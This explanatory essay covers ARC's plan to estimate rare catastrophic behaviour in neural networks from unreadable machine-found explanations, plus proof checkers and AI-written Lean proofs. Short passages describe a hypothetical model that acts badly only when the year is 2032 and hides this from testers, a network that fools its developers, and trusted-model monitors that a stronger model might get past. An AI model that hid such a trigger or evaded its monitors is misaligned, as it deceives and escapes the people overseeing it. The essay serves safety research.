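# Trusting machine-found explanations of neural networks that no human can read

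## Why anyone would rely on an explanation that nobody can read

A machine-found explanation of a neural network is a description of the network's internal structure found by a search procedure or an AI system instead of a human researcher. Some AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, hope to use such explanations to estimate how often a system would do something catastrophic. These explanations could be as large as the network, which would make them too long for anyone to read. The idea comes mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. Nobody has yet carried it out on a trained network of practical size.

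A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and fixed arithmetic that combines them with an input to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a prediction of the next piece of text. No person chooses the parameters. They start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent changes them in small steps. It runs the network on examples, scores the errors, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times. Developers pick the examples and the scoring rule. The result is a program that works but has none of the named parts, comments or design documents that a programmer would leave behind.

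Gradient descent improves a model's average score, but a model with a good average can still produce terrible outputs on a few inputs, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Failures that are rare in testing still matter, because a popular model handles far more inputs after release than before. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) puts the traffic at billions of queries a day. Users can also search for the bad inputs and share them, making failures that were rare in testing common in use.

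Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, described a more troubling case, in which a model checks on every input whether the year is 2032. It behaves exactly as its developers wish unless the answer is yes, in which case it does something completely different. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice the inconsistencies and keep behaving well.

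### The limits of sampling

The usual way to measure a failure rate is to run the network on randomly drawn inputs and count the failures. Suppose a tester does 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing no failures is about 99 percent if the true failure rate is one in a million, and 99.999999 percent if it is one in a trillion. Either way, the tester will almost certainly see no failures and be unable to tell which rate is right. By the standard statistical rule, the tester can conclude only, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The difference matters for a model that answers a billion queries a day, because the higher rate means about a thousand failures daily and the lower rate means about one every thousand days.

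A bigger budget moves this limit but doesn't remove it. A tester with a billion runs, the budget Hilton used as his illustration, is in the same position for anything rarer than one in a billion. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, note that once the probability falls below 1/N, an estimate from N samples does worse than a guess of zero. For a rare event of probability p, the typical error of the sampled rate is about √(p/N), while a guess of zero is off by p. The sampling error is larger whenever p is less than 1/N because, on the rare occasions when a failure turns up, the tester reports a rate of at least 1/N, which is far too high.

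OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how often its models show particular behaviours on realistic prompts. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), when behaviours are rare enough, the simulation becomes too imprecise to distinguish their rates.

Testers can search for bad inputs instead of waiting for them. They can also estimate how often failures occur by sampling from a distribution in which failures are more common and then correcting for the change. In experiments on small language models, this has so far worked better than extrapolating from the network's internals. But it depends on finding at least one bad input, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that leads to one particular output would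 take far too much computation, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that output. Knowing how a model produces an output can therefore let testers estimate its probability even when they can't find an input that leads to it.

Wu and Hilton call the general task low-probability estimation. Given a distribution D of inputs, a model M and a formally specified yes-or-no property C of the model's outputs, the task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D, even when that probability is too small to estimate by sampling. The estimate applies only to D, so a tester worried about 2032 has to choose a D that gives some probability, however small, to inputs that look as if they come from 2032.

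### The parts of the plan

In this application, C is a catastrophe detector, a program that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC's *Competing with sampling* suggests building one from existing AI models that investigate each output at length. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes using a weaker but trusted model to check a stronger model's proposals. The trusted model gets extra time, can question the stronger model and run experiments, and flags anything it cannot understand. The same post acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build a detector with the right properties. A much more capable model might propose something catastrophic that the detector labels 0 every time. This scheme estimates only how often the detector outputs 1, so how well it estimates the risk of catastrophe depends on the detector's accuracy.

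Running the detector on every output after release would make an estimate unnecessary, but the detector may take far more compute to run than the model. ARC wants an estimate before release, and its plan for getting one has three more parts.

The estimator, G, is an algorithm that takes the network's parameters, an explanation and a tolerance for error, and returns an estimate of the probability. The explanation, π, is a string in some formal language that records structure inside the network. The explainer, E, is whatever produces π. In ARC's version, E runs alongside training and records structure as gradient descent builds it, using an amount of compute comparable to that of the training itself. Developers would then adjust the network to lower G's estimate while also searching for input distributions on which the estimate is high, and they could do both without anyone having seen a catastrophe.

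ARC also requires G to be mechanistic, though it doesn't formally define the term. Its working rule, given in its 2026 account of its research, is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A mechanistic estimate has to follow from the network's structure. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator with a good explanation can do at least as well as sampling for the same computing time, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

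The scheme doesn't require anyone to read the explanation. ARC expects the structures inside trained networks to be too complex for humans to understand fully, and it accepts that the explanation π "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". A shorter summary that people could read might leave out something important. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a feature that tracks lethality, which could matter a great deal to the probability of catastrophe but be almost useless for describing the model's typical behaviour. A summary that aims to capture typical behaviour would omit that feature.

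Wu and colleagues have beaten sampling on wide networks with random parameters, where there is no training for E to follow and no π to find. Trained networks are still an open problem. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named finding specific enough explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there was no simple argument for why it should be feasible.

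### A catastrophe with three conditions

ARC's own illustration shows what structure could buy. Suppose that an examination of the detector reveals that it outputs 1 only when three separate conditions all hold. Suppose also that an examination of the model and the input distribution reveals that the conditions are independent, meaning that whether one holds has no bearing on whether the others do. Each holds on one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then the product of the three:

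10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

A tester who ran the model and waited would need about 10¹⁸ runs to expect a single catastrophe. Knowing the structure, the tester needs to estimate only the three separate rates. About a million runs for each, or 3 million in all, would give a rough figure. Estimating each rate to within 10 percent would take about 100 million runs per rate, still far fewer than 10¹⁸. If the conditions have structure of their own, the number of runs could fall further.

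Hilton described how such conditions might look inside the 2032 model. Testers who cannot write a convincing newspaper from the future randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name. The algorithm might then find three neurons (single units of the network) that each check one detail, and find that the model behaves badly if all three fire together. It could do this without identifying the name or other details that activate them.

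The figure of 10⁻¹⁸ depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose they are modestly dependent, so that one in a thousand of the inputs that meet the first condition also meets the second, and one in a thousand of the inputs that meet both also meets the third. Each condition can still hold on one input in a million, but the probability of catastrophe is now 10⁻¹², a million times higher. At a billion queries a day, the average time between catastrophes falls from nearly three million years to under three years.

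The 3 million runs would not reveal the mistake. They would contain about three inputs that meet the first condition, and the chance that any of the three also meets the second is about 0.3 percent. A tester would need around a billion runs to expect one input that meets both. So the claim of independence has to come from the analysis of structure, that is, from π, rather than from the samples.

Claims of this kind do fail. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a small network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and whose second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1. An estimator that models one layer at a time, and cannot track the function, treats the two answers as independent coin flips and returns 0.5. In real language models, one of Wu and Hilton's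 own methods splits the network's final internal state into two parts and recombines the parts from different runs as if they were independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that the method guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated, which is a weaker property, and that its estimates for rare events tend to be too high. Overestimating the risk of a catastrophe is safer than underestimating it, but the three conditions above show that the error can just as well go the other way.

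ARC does not promise that its independence claims are provable, or even that they are all true. It argues that when one is false, some further structure explains why, and that E could repair the estimate by adding this structure to π. This is a conjecture, and the repair depends on E finding the structure.

A person can look at three conditions and consider whether they might be linked. But an explanation as large as a modern network could contain billions of such claims, about quantities that have no names. Someone who checked one claim every second, without sleep, would need more than 31 years to check a billion. G does not check them either, since ARC's specification lets it take π as given. Because the estimate may multiply many small numbers, one false claim can shift the result by a factor of a million, as it did above.

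### Three things that go by the same name

People use "machine-found explanation" to mean a formal string fitted by search (such as ARC's π), a description in ordinary language, or a formal proof. Each would have to meet different conditions to be trusted.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* sketches how a search could produce the formal string. Researchers write a generic explanation with free parameters, and gradient descent tunes them. Explanations are scored by what ARC calls surprise accounting, which adds the surprise that remains given the explanation to the length of the explanation, both in bits. The resulting estimate is a best guess that can be revised if somebody points out more structure.

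In automated interpretability, AI systems write and test ordinary-language explanations of what parts of a network do. For example, a system might write that a certain neuron responds to dates after 2030. Anyone can read and assess one such sentence, but nobody could assess ten million of them. The sentence also doesn't specify a number, so G could not calculate anything from it without much more interpretation.

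A formal proof written by an AI system may be just as unreadable as π, but a small program can check each step and accept or reject the proof. A false step gets the proof rejected, whereas a false claim in π just makes the resulting number wrong. People still have to trust the program and make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. A proof also has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question, and ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks for this reason. Hash functions are a smaller example of the difficulty. Everyone treats their outputs as random, but for some of them a proof seems out of reach.

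### Four views on what would justify trust

ARC would trust the procedure, on the grounds that nobody has to inspect or verify any particular π if E and G together give accurate estimates on average over training runs. A stricter view is that each explanation needs a certificate, which a program simple enough for people to vet can accept or reject. People could also judge an explanation by its record of correct predictions, as they judge a weather forecaster. The last view is that people must still understand certain parts themselves, such as the definition of a catastrophe, even if they leave the rest to machines.

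## The view that an algorithm should read the explanation

In 2022, Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director, made its case for having an algorithm, rather than a person, read explanations of neural networks. Researchers who study the internals of these networks often want explanations that are short or that a person can follow. Either requirement rules out explanations that are correct but long and strange, so finding any explanation at all should be easier than finding one a person can understand.

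Dropping the human reader also lets researchers treat finding an explanation as a search problem with an objective that is easy to compute. Given a formal definition of an explanation and a program that can verify one, a computer can score candidates and keep the best, whereas researchers can't run gradient descent on a person's feeling of having understood something.

Christiano addressed the suspicion that ARC was merely moving the whole difficulty of alignment into a step called "finding explanations". He answered that people who work on alignment often struggle even to define what they want, so turning part of that difficulty into a precise search problem would be progress, even if the search proved intractable.

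He hoped the search would be feasible because an explanation might be no larger than the model it explains. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If some behaviour of the model, such as a tendency to use the words "happy" and "smile" together, has an explanation with no more parameters than that, an exhaustive search for the explanation would take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model. Real training, however, changes a network in small steps, so at each step a change of the same size or smaller would have to be enough to update the explanation.

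Christiano had a counterexample to the claim about size. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. Explaining a regularity in the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation can be longer than the rules. But he argued that such a pattern matters only if the grid is large enough for it to appear repeatedly by chance. A search that uses as much compute as the simulation should therefore find the pattern just as quickly. This left him with a weaker conjecture, that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding and running the model. He had neither a proof of it nor a clear counterexample.

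### The matching sampling principle

Eric Neyman wrote in *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) that most interpretability research aims for partial, human understanding, whereas ARC aims for "full, algorithmic understanding". An algorithm understands a network in this sense if it can use an explanation to estimate the network's behaviour accurately. The standard he gave for accuracy is the matching sampling principle.

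Write M_θ for a network with architecture M and parameters θ, which takes an n-bit input and returns a number. The task is to estimate its mean output over random inputs. If the network ends in a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 or 0, this mean is the probability of catastrophe. Neyman's first version of the principle holds that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

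- length: |π| ≤ O(|θ|)
- running time: G(θ, π, ε) takes at most O((1/ε²) × Time(M_θ))
- error: (G(θ, π, ε) − mean of M_θ)² ≤ ε² × variance of M_θ
- G is mechanistic

The O means "up to some fixed multiple". If ε is 0.01, then 1/ε² is 10,000, and G may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. The error limit is the squared error expected from averaging 10,000 random runs, so G must be at least as accurate as sampling that takes about the same time. The limit on length keeps π to roughly the size of the network, so that the explainer E can learn it alongside the parameters with a similar amount of computation.

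An example from Neyman shows how strictly he means "mechanistic". Suppose π contains only a crude argument that the mean output is 0, and G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would report a mean of 1, but G must report 100/2ⁿ (about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for 100-bit inputs), because it has computed the output for only 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and has no structural argument that the others give the same output.

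If the network really returns 1 on every input, G's answer is wrong by almost the largest possible amount. It also breaks the error limit, because a constant output has zero variance and the limit then requires G to be exactly right. ARC holds that a constant output has a short explanation, and that π must contain it. Under this rule, G depends heavily on π, because it cannot use experience to fill in what the explanation leaves out.

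Michael Winer, giving his own view of the research at ARC in 2026, applies the same rule to every part of a network. If two neurons fire together in 100 samples, G may not assume that they do so on other inputs. G also may not build an elaborate object out of the network and trust its average over 100 samples. Training has optimised the network to look good to its developers, possibly by fooling them, and a component could mislead a tester just as the whole network could. G may still choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions about the others.

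It is not obvious that G could ever match a sampler with this handicap, but Neyman argues that it can, using the example of a circuit with 100 input bits. A crude calculation puts the circuit's mean output at 0.5, but the true mean is 0.49, a difference that a sampler can detect with about 10,000 runs. ARC holds that if the gap is too large to be chance, some structure must explain it. Its no-coincidence conjecture generalizes this belief.

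For example, different parts of the circuit may share inputs. Take the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/16. But the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. Given an explanation that x₂ is shared, G can correct this estimate without running the circuit.

Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and that 49 percent of their 1,024 settings give 1 for no deeper reason. Here π lists which bits matter, and G runs all 1,024 settings and gets the exact answer with about a tenth of the sampler's computation. With time for only 512 runs, G would count the 1s among those and estimate that half of the remaining settings give 1, which would be only somewhat more accurate than a sampler with the same 512 runs. Cases like this are why the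 principle requires G only to match sampling. Neyman expects that an estimator which matches sampling on every network would far outperform sampling on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

### When the explanation states the answer

Neyman points out a loophole in the first version of the principle. The explanation π could be just the mean, written as a number, and G could print it. This would satisfy the limits on length, time and error without explaining anything.

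His repair gives the network a second input, c, which works like a question about the network. The explanation has to be fixed without reference to c. Somebody then draws c at random, and G has to estimate the mean output over x for that particular c. The error condition becomes an average:

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − mean over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x of M_θ(c, x)

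If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions. An explanation the size of a trillion-parameter network can hold only a tiny fraction of the answers. To do well on average, it has to help G answer questions it does not list.

The condition does not require accuracy on every question, because that would be impossible. In some architectures, c could encode any computer program, which the network then runs on x. G would have to predict the behaviour of even the hardest program to predict, using an explanation written before the program was chosen.

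### Trusting the explainer

So far, the principle is only that a good π exists, which does not help a developer who cannot find it. Neyman therefore gives a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which determines the starting parameters and every later random choice, and produces θ. The explainer E takes the same seed and produces π in at most a fixed multiple of T's running time. Because E has the seed, it can follow the whole training run. The error condition is the same, except that the average is now over seeds as well as questions. If E takes as much computation as T, explaining a network doubles the computation needed to make it, which Neyman considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

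In 2022, Christiano assumed that a program would verify explanations. The 2025 version has no such program, and an appendix to *Competing with sampling* gives two reasons for letting G take π as given.

One argument is that developers need accurate estimates, and the error condition already covers the estimates G makes from the explanation π that E writes. If E often put false statements into π and they affected the estimates, the average error would exceed the limit and the pair would fail the condition. The guarantee therefore applies to E and G together, not to any particular π.

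The other is that E can record true and useful facts that would take too much computation to check. Suppose T generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest mean output. Its mean is high by luck, not because of any structure in the network. E has followed the selection, so it can record in π that this network had the highest mean of a million, and G can use that to raise its estimate. But the final parameters contain no short proof of this fact, so G must either use the statement without checking it or ignore it.

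Neyman also works out that for explanations to be checkable, G's time limit would have to be |θ| times longer, rising to O((|θ|/ε²) × Time(M_θ)). This is because parameters that take |θ| bits to write down have 2^|θ| possible settings, and somebody could choose the setting whose mean output lies furthest from what its structure suggests. The most extreme of that many random draws lies roughly √|θ| times further out than a typical one, so its squared error is about |θ| times larger. Unless π can simply include the fact that the setting was chosen this way, G needs about |θ| times as much computation to correct the error. With a trillion parameters the factor is at least 10¹², which would turn a one-second calculation into one of about 32,000 years. Neyman does not expect anyone to be able to run a computation that long.

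The first reason is nearly true by definition. A pair that satisfies the condition gives accurate estimates, but someone still has to establish that a particular E and G satisfy it. They could use a mathematical proof about the training process, or compare the pair's estimates with measured results over many training runs. Without either, a developer with an unreadable π has no guarantee that the estimates are accurate.

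The average error over seeds could also stay within the limit even if one seed in a billion led to a completely wrong estimate, and a developer releases only one network, from one seed. That risk might be acceptable if the bad seeds are a matter of luck, but less so if whatever makes a network dangerous also makes it hard to explain, because the estimate would then be wrong for the very networks it is meant to catch.

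### A question that nobody drew at random

Averaging over questions creates a similar problem, because developers want to know how likely a network is to cause a catastrophe rather than the answer to a random question about it.

Suppose the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and G has the budget of a million runs, so that ε² is 10⁻⁶. The variance is then at most 1/4, so the average squared error may be as high as 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. G could be off by 1, the largest possible error, on one question in four million and still satisfy the condition if it were exactly right on the rest. The question about catastrophe could be among those it gets wrong.

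Neyman's setup of the problem gives a partial answer. He treats the catastrophe detector as part of M_θ, so every question can be about catastrophe, with c selecting only the context, such as a type of user or task. The error in the overall catastrophe rate is at most the root-mean-square error across contexts. A guarantee for random contexts therefore carries over to the overall rate, but not to a single context that somebody has picked out, as developers would when searching for inputs with a high estimated risk.

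For rare events, an estimator is also allowed too much error, because it only has to match sampling. With N runs, sampling does worse than a guess of zero for any probability below 1/N, so an estimator could pass by always answering zero for such events. Even if the matching sampling principle is true, it therefore guarantees nothing about catastrophes rarer than 1/N. Neyman expects estimators to do much better than the bound on trained networks, and ARC's hopes for low-probability estimation depend on this expectation.

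David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, set out his doubts about the plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). In a 2026 comment, a researcher who had returned to ARC described how its thinking had since changed to address the problem of specific questions. ARC now imagines a family of estimators, one for each computing budget. A network of a trillion parameters would have a single π of about the same size, which should be enough for typical questions. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need n more bits of advice.

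The figure of n bits follows the same logic as the length limit on π. Choosing one question out of 2ⁿ takes n bits of information, and that choice can single out a case in which the network happens to behave unusually. For catastrophes, though, n could be enormous, because stating the question exactly means writing down the detector, and a detector made from several large AI models has trillions of parameters. The advice would then be a second explanation about as large as the first. ARC might be able to accept that, since its plan already allows an explanation as large as the thing it explains.

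Question-specific advice also brings back the problem that random questions were meant to solve. A probability takes only about 64 bits to write down, so if the question is settled in advance, the extra advice could just contain a number for G to print. Averaging over training runs still offers some protection, because E has to get the number right to pass. But E cannot measure the rate of a very rare event by sampling, any more than a tester can. Only the requirement that the estimate be mechanistic would then separate a real explanation from a guess, and that is the one condition nobody has defined.

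### Results for random networks

ARC's mathematical results so far do not depend on finding an explanation. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, an outline of the programme, distinguishes three settings: random problems, worst-case problems with the best possible advice, and trained networks whose advice E must learn during training on the same compute budget. Most of the results are in the random setting. By late 2025 ARC had mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating how often a random input satisfies a list of random logical conditions.

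The most developed result, by Wu and colleagues, is on multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. These are simple networks in which every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the layer before. Their parameters, called weights, are random. The algorithm receives the weights of one such network and has to estimate its mean output for inputs drawn randomly from a bell curve.

Their method, cumulant propagation, passes statistics called cumulants through the network in place of actual inputs. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, and are all zero for an exact bell curve. The algorithm starts with the exact cumulants of the inputs and updates them one layer at a time.

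In each layer, the network first multiplies its current values by a matrix of weights, and the algorithm calculates the effect on the cumulants exactly. The network then applies an activation function to each value, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The algorithm approximates this function with a polynomial, estimates the new cumulants, and discards most of those above a chosen order K. At the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulant of the output as its estimate of the mean, without ever running the network on an input.

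The approximation works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions. The totals therefore closely follow a bell curve, and the discarded cumulants are small. As the width n grows, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove that for any fixed depth and small enough errors, the best version of their algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm's speed advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

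The experiments compared the algorithm's estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. At width 256, for the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they became less accurate than sampling when K reached 4. The theory predicts they would be more accurate than sampling again in a wider network. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or when the network is narrow and the required error keeps shrinking.

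The experiment closest to ARC's purpose concerned rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the network output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the mean output the probability of exceeding 3. They allowed the algorithm roughly as much computation as N = 5,695 samples would take. Its relative error stayed under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, which is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, and it beat all the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. This shows that, at least for random networks, an estimator can give useful figures for events that would almost certainly not appear in sampling with the same amount of computation.

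Wu and colleagues also used the estimates for training. In ordinary distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher on sampled inputs. They instead applied gradient descent to their algorithm's estimate of the student's error. A student of width 8 learned well from a random teacher of width 16, but slightly less efficiently than with sampled inputs. They suggest this may be because the student stops being random once it starts to learn, so the algorithm's guarantees no longer apply to it.

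ARC has since set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd, inviting outsiders to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs.

All of this work tests G without testing whether a machine-found explanation can be trusted, because π is empty for a random network. The theorem for wide random networks is the sort of guarantee that ARC wants, since it is proven and holds on average over seeds, but it covers only the case where π cannot contain a false statement.

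### The search for structure in trained networks

The first case ARC tried in which π has some content was a network with two layers of weights. The first layer is random and very wide, and gradient descent trains the second. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the method discards high-order cumulants and the trained weights could make those large. The alternative was to approximate the network by a polynomial in its inputs. The explanation π would be tables of the polynomial's coefficients. ARC believes E could build up these tables during training, and G would use them to calculate the mean. As of late 2025, ARC could finish the calculation by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for other cases.

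Even a complete solution would test ARC's view only mildly. G would take the coefficients from π without recalculating them, so a wrong coefficient would lead to a wrong estimate. But each coefficient has a definite value, so researchers with enough compute could catch E's mistakes by recalculating it from the weights. They could not check a statement such as "this network won out of a million" in this way.

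Networks in which every layer is trained have been much harder to explain, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. One task ARC has concentrated on is finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC aims to explain why a network is right as often as it is, derive its accuracy from the explanation, and only then check the figure by sampling. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, according to a summary of *AlgZoo*, and GPT-3 has more than five billion times as many.

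This is a record of what people have managed to understand, whereas ARC's plan needs an automated search, which might succeed where people fail. But the search needs a formal language for writing π and a score for ranking explanations, and researchers usually develop these using examples they already understand.

In 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem about identifying structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". His best guess is that π should be a kind of compressed description of the network. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its network. That description is short but would take far too long to run, so π might consist of a series of programs, each longer and faster than the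 one before.

Neyman had sketched a version of this idea in which G does check something. The explanation is a shorter program that quickly rebuilds θ. G runs it, confirms that the result is θ, and then applies an estimator designed for programs that cannot be compressed further. The check would catch an explanation that described the wrong network, but not one that missed some of the structure. To rule that out, G would need to know that no shorter program exists, which is much harder to establish. Missing structure made the 10⁻¹⁸ estimate for the three conditions wrong by a factor of a million.

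Matolcsi's main worry was that the search would focus on the wrong things. A network might have learned both that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without any theory connecting them. A search that gets a better score for deeper explanations could use up its resources rediscovering the theory of gravity before it reached anything related to deception. He called this the problem of capacity allocation and wrote that ARC did not know how to solve it.

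The 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* replies that the problem has largely gone away, because π now describes all the structure that training put into the network, so E no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. G works out details without structure when a question requires them. Facts about the outside world still need separate treatment, but ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational task. It should be possible, for example, to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. The commenter admits that the new answers may not be more comforting than the old ones, but considers them bolder and easier to prove wrong. They replace a vague problem with a definite one, but they also require E to capture everything that a network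 has learned.

People who know the plan well think it is unlikely to succeed. Matolcsi wrote that ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious version a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, and put his own figure at about zero. After returning to lead ARC in 2026, Christiano gave it about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them will be about as easy as training the networks.

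## The view that an explanation needs a certificate a simple program can check

ARC's estimator takes the explanation π as given, so a developer who relies on its estimates also relies on whatever produced π. On a stricter view, developers should accept an unreadable explanation only if it comes with a certificate, meaning information that lets a small, well-understood program check it. This can work because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A hard sudoku may take hours to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute, no matter who filled it in. ARC decided against requiring certificates, partly because checkable explanations could make the estimator far too slow.

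### How a proof checker works

Formal proofs are the best-developed kind of certificate. A formal proof starts from axioms and proceeds by fixed rules, in a language exact enough for a computer to follow. One rule, for example, allows a step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". People and AI systems write these proofs with software such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). The software's kernel, a fairly short program, checks that each step of the finished proof follows by one of the rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

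Authors seldom write out the basic steps. They give broader commands, such as one to simplify an equation, and other parts of the software expand these into basic steps. Those parts are large and may contain bugs, but the kernel rechecks everything they produce, so neither they nor the author have to be reliable. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes writing proofs well suited to language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model makes up and the model has to try again.

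The trusted base consists of the parts of the process that must be correct for the verdict to mean anything, and that nothing else in the process checks. For a Lean proof, these are the kernel, the computer that runs it, the axioms, and the statement of the theorem with its definitions. The trusted base stays the same size however long the proof is.

### A proof that nobody can survey

Philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs long before AI systems wrote any. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked the arrangements and found that none could appear in such a map. The check took more than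 1,000 hours of computing, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians could not survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning that they could not read it through and see that the conclusion follows. They had to accept the crucial step on the evidence that the computer had worked properly, much as a physicist accepts an experimental result. Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician, Simon, whose results had held up so often that his colleagues came to accept "Simon says" as grounds for a theorem, even when they couldn't follow his argument. Tymoczko thought there was good evidence that the computer was reliable, but that relying on it was still an appeal to authority.

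Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, and is not part of what makes something a proof. On his account, computers changed how people check proofs but did not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always depended on calculations, and therefore on the belief that whoever did them had made no mistakes.

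Proof checkers have since changed what people have to take on trust. Appel and Haken's programs were used only for their proof of the four-color theorem, so other work might never have exposed a bug in them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Rocq. The proof is about 60,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel that checked it also checks every other Rocq proof, so many people have had reason to look for faults in it. Simon's colleagues had no such kernel, so they could only follow his argument or take his word for it. ARC's plan would put developers in a similar position with the explainer E.

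### What people still have to read

AI systems now write formal proofs much longer than Gonthier's. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take five months. But anyone who trusts the kernel has to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it.

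In other cases, the definitions take more work to check. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. A reader of either proof has to confirm that the Lean definitions of VP and VNP match the classes complexity theorists mean.

For software, the definitions must also describe the machine that runs it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs come to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

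The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Because this only samples the possible inputs, it can miss rare crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes for 239 of the test programs. That is more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs, too many for any amount of sampling to cover.

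The proofs establish that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so the model is part of the trusted base. They don't establish that a library works correctly, so an image decoder that always returned the wrong picture could satisfy the theorem if it always exited normally.

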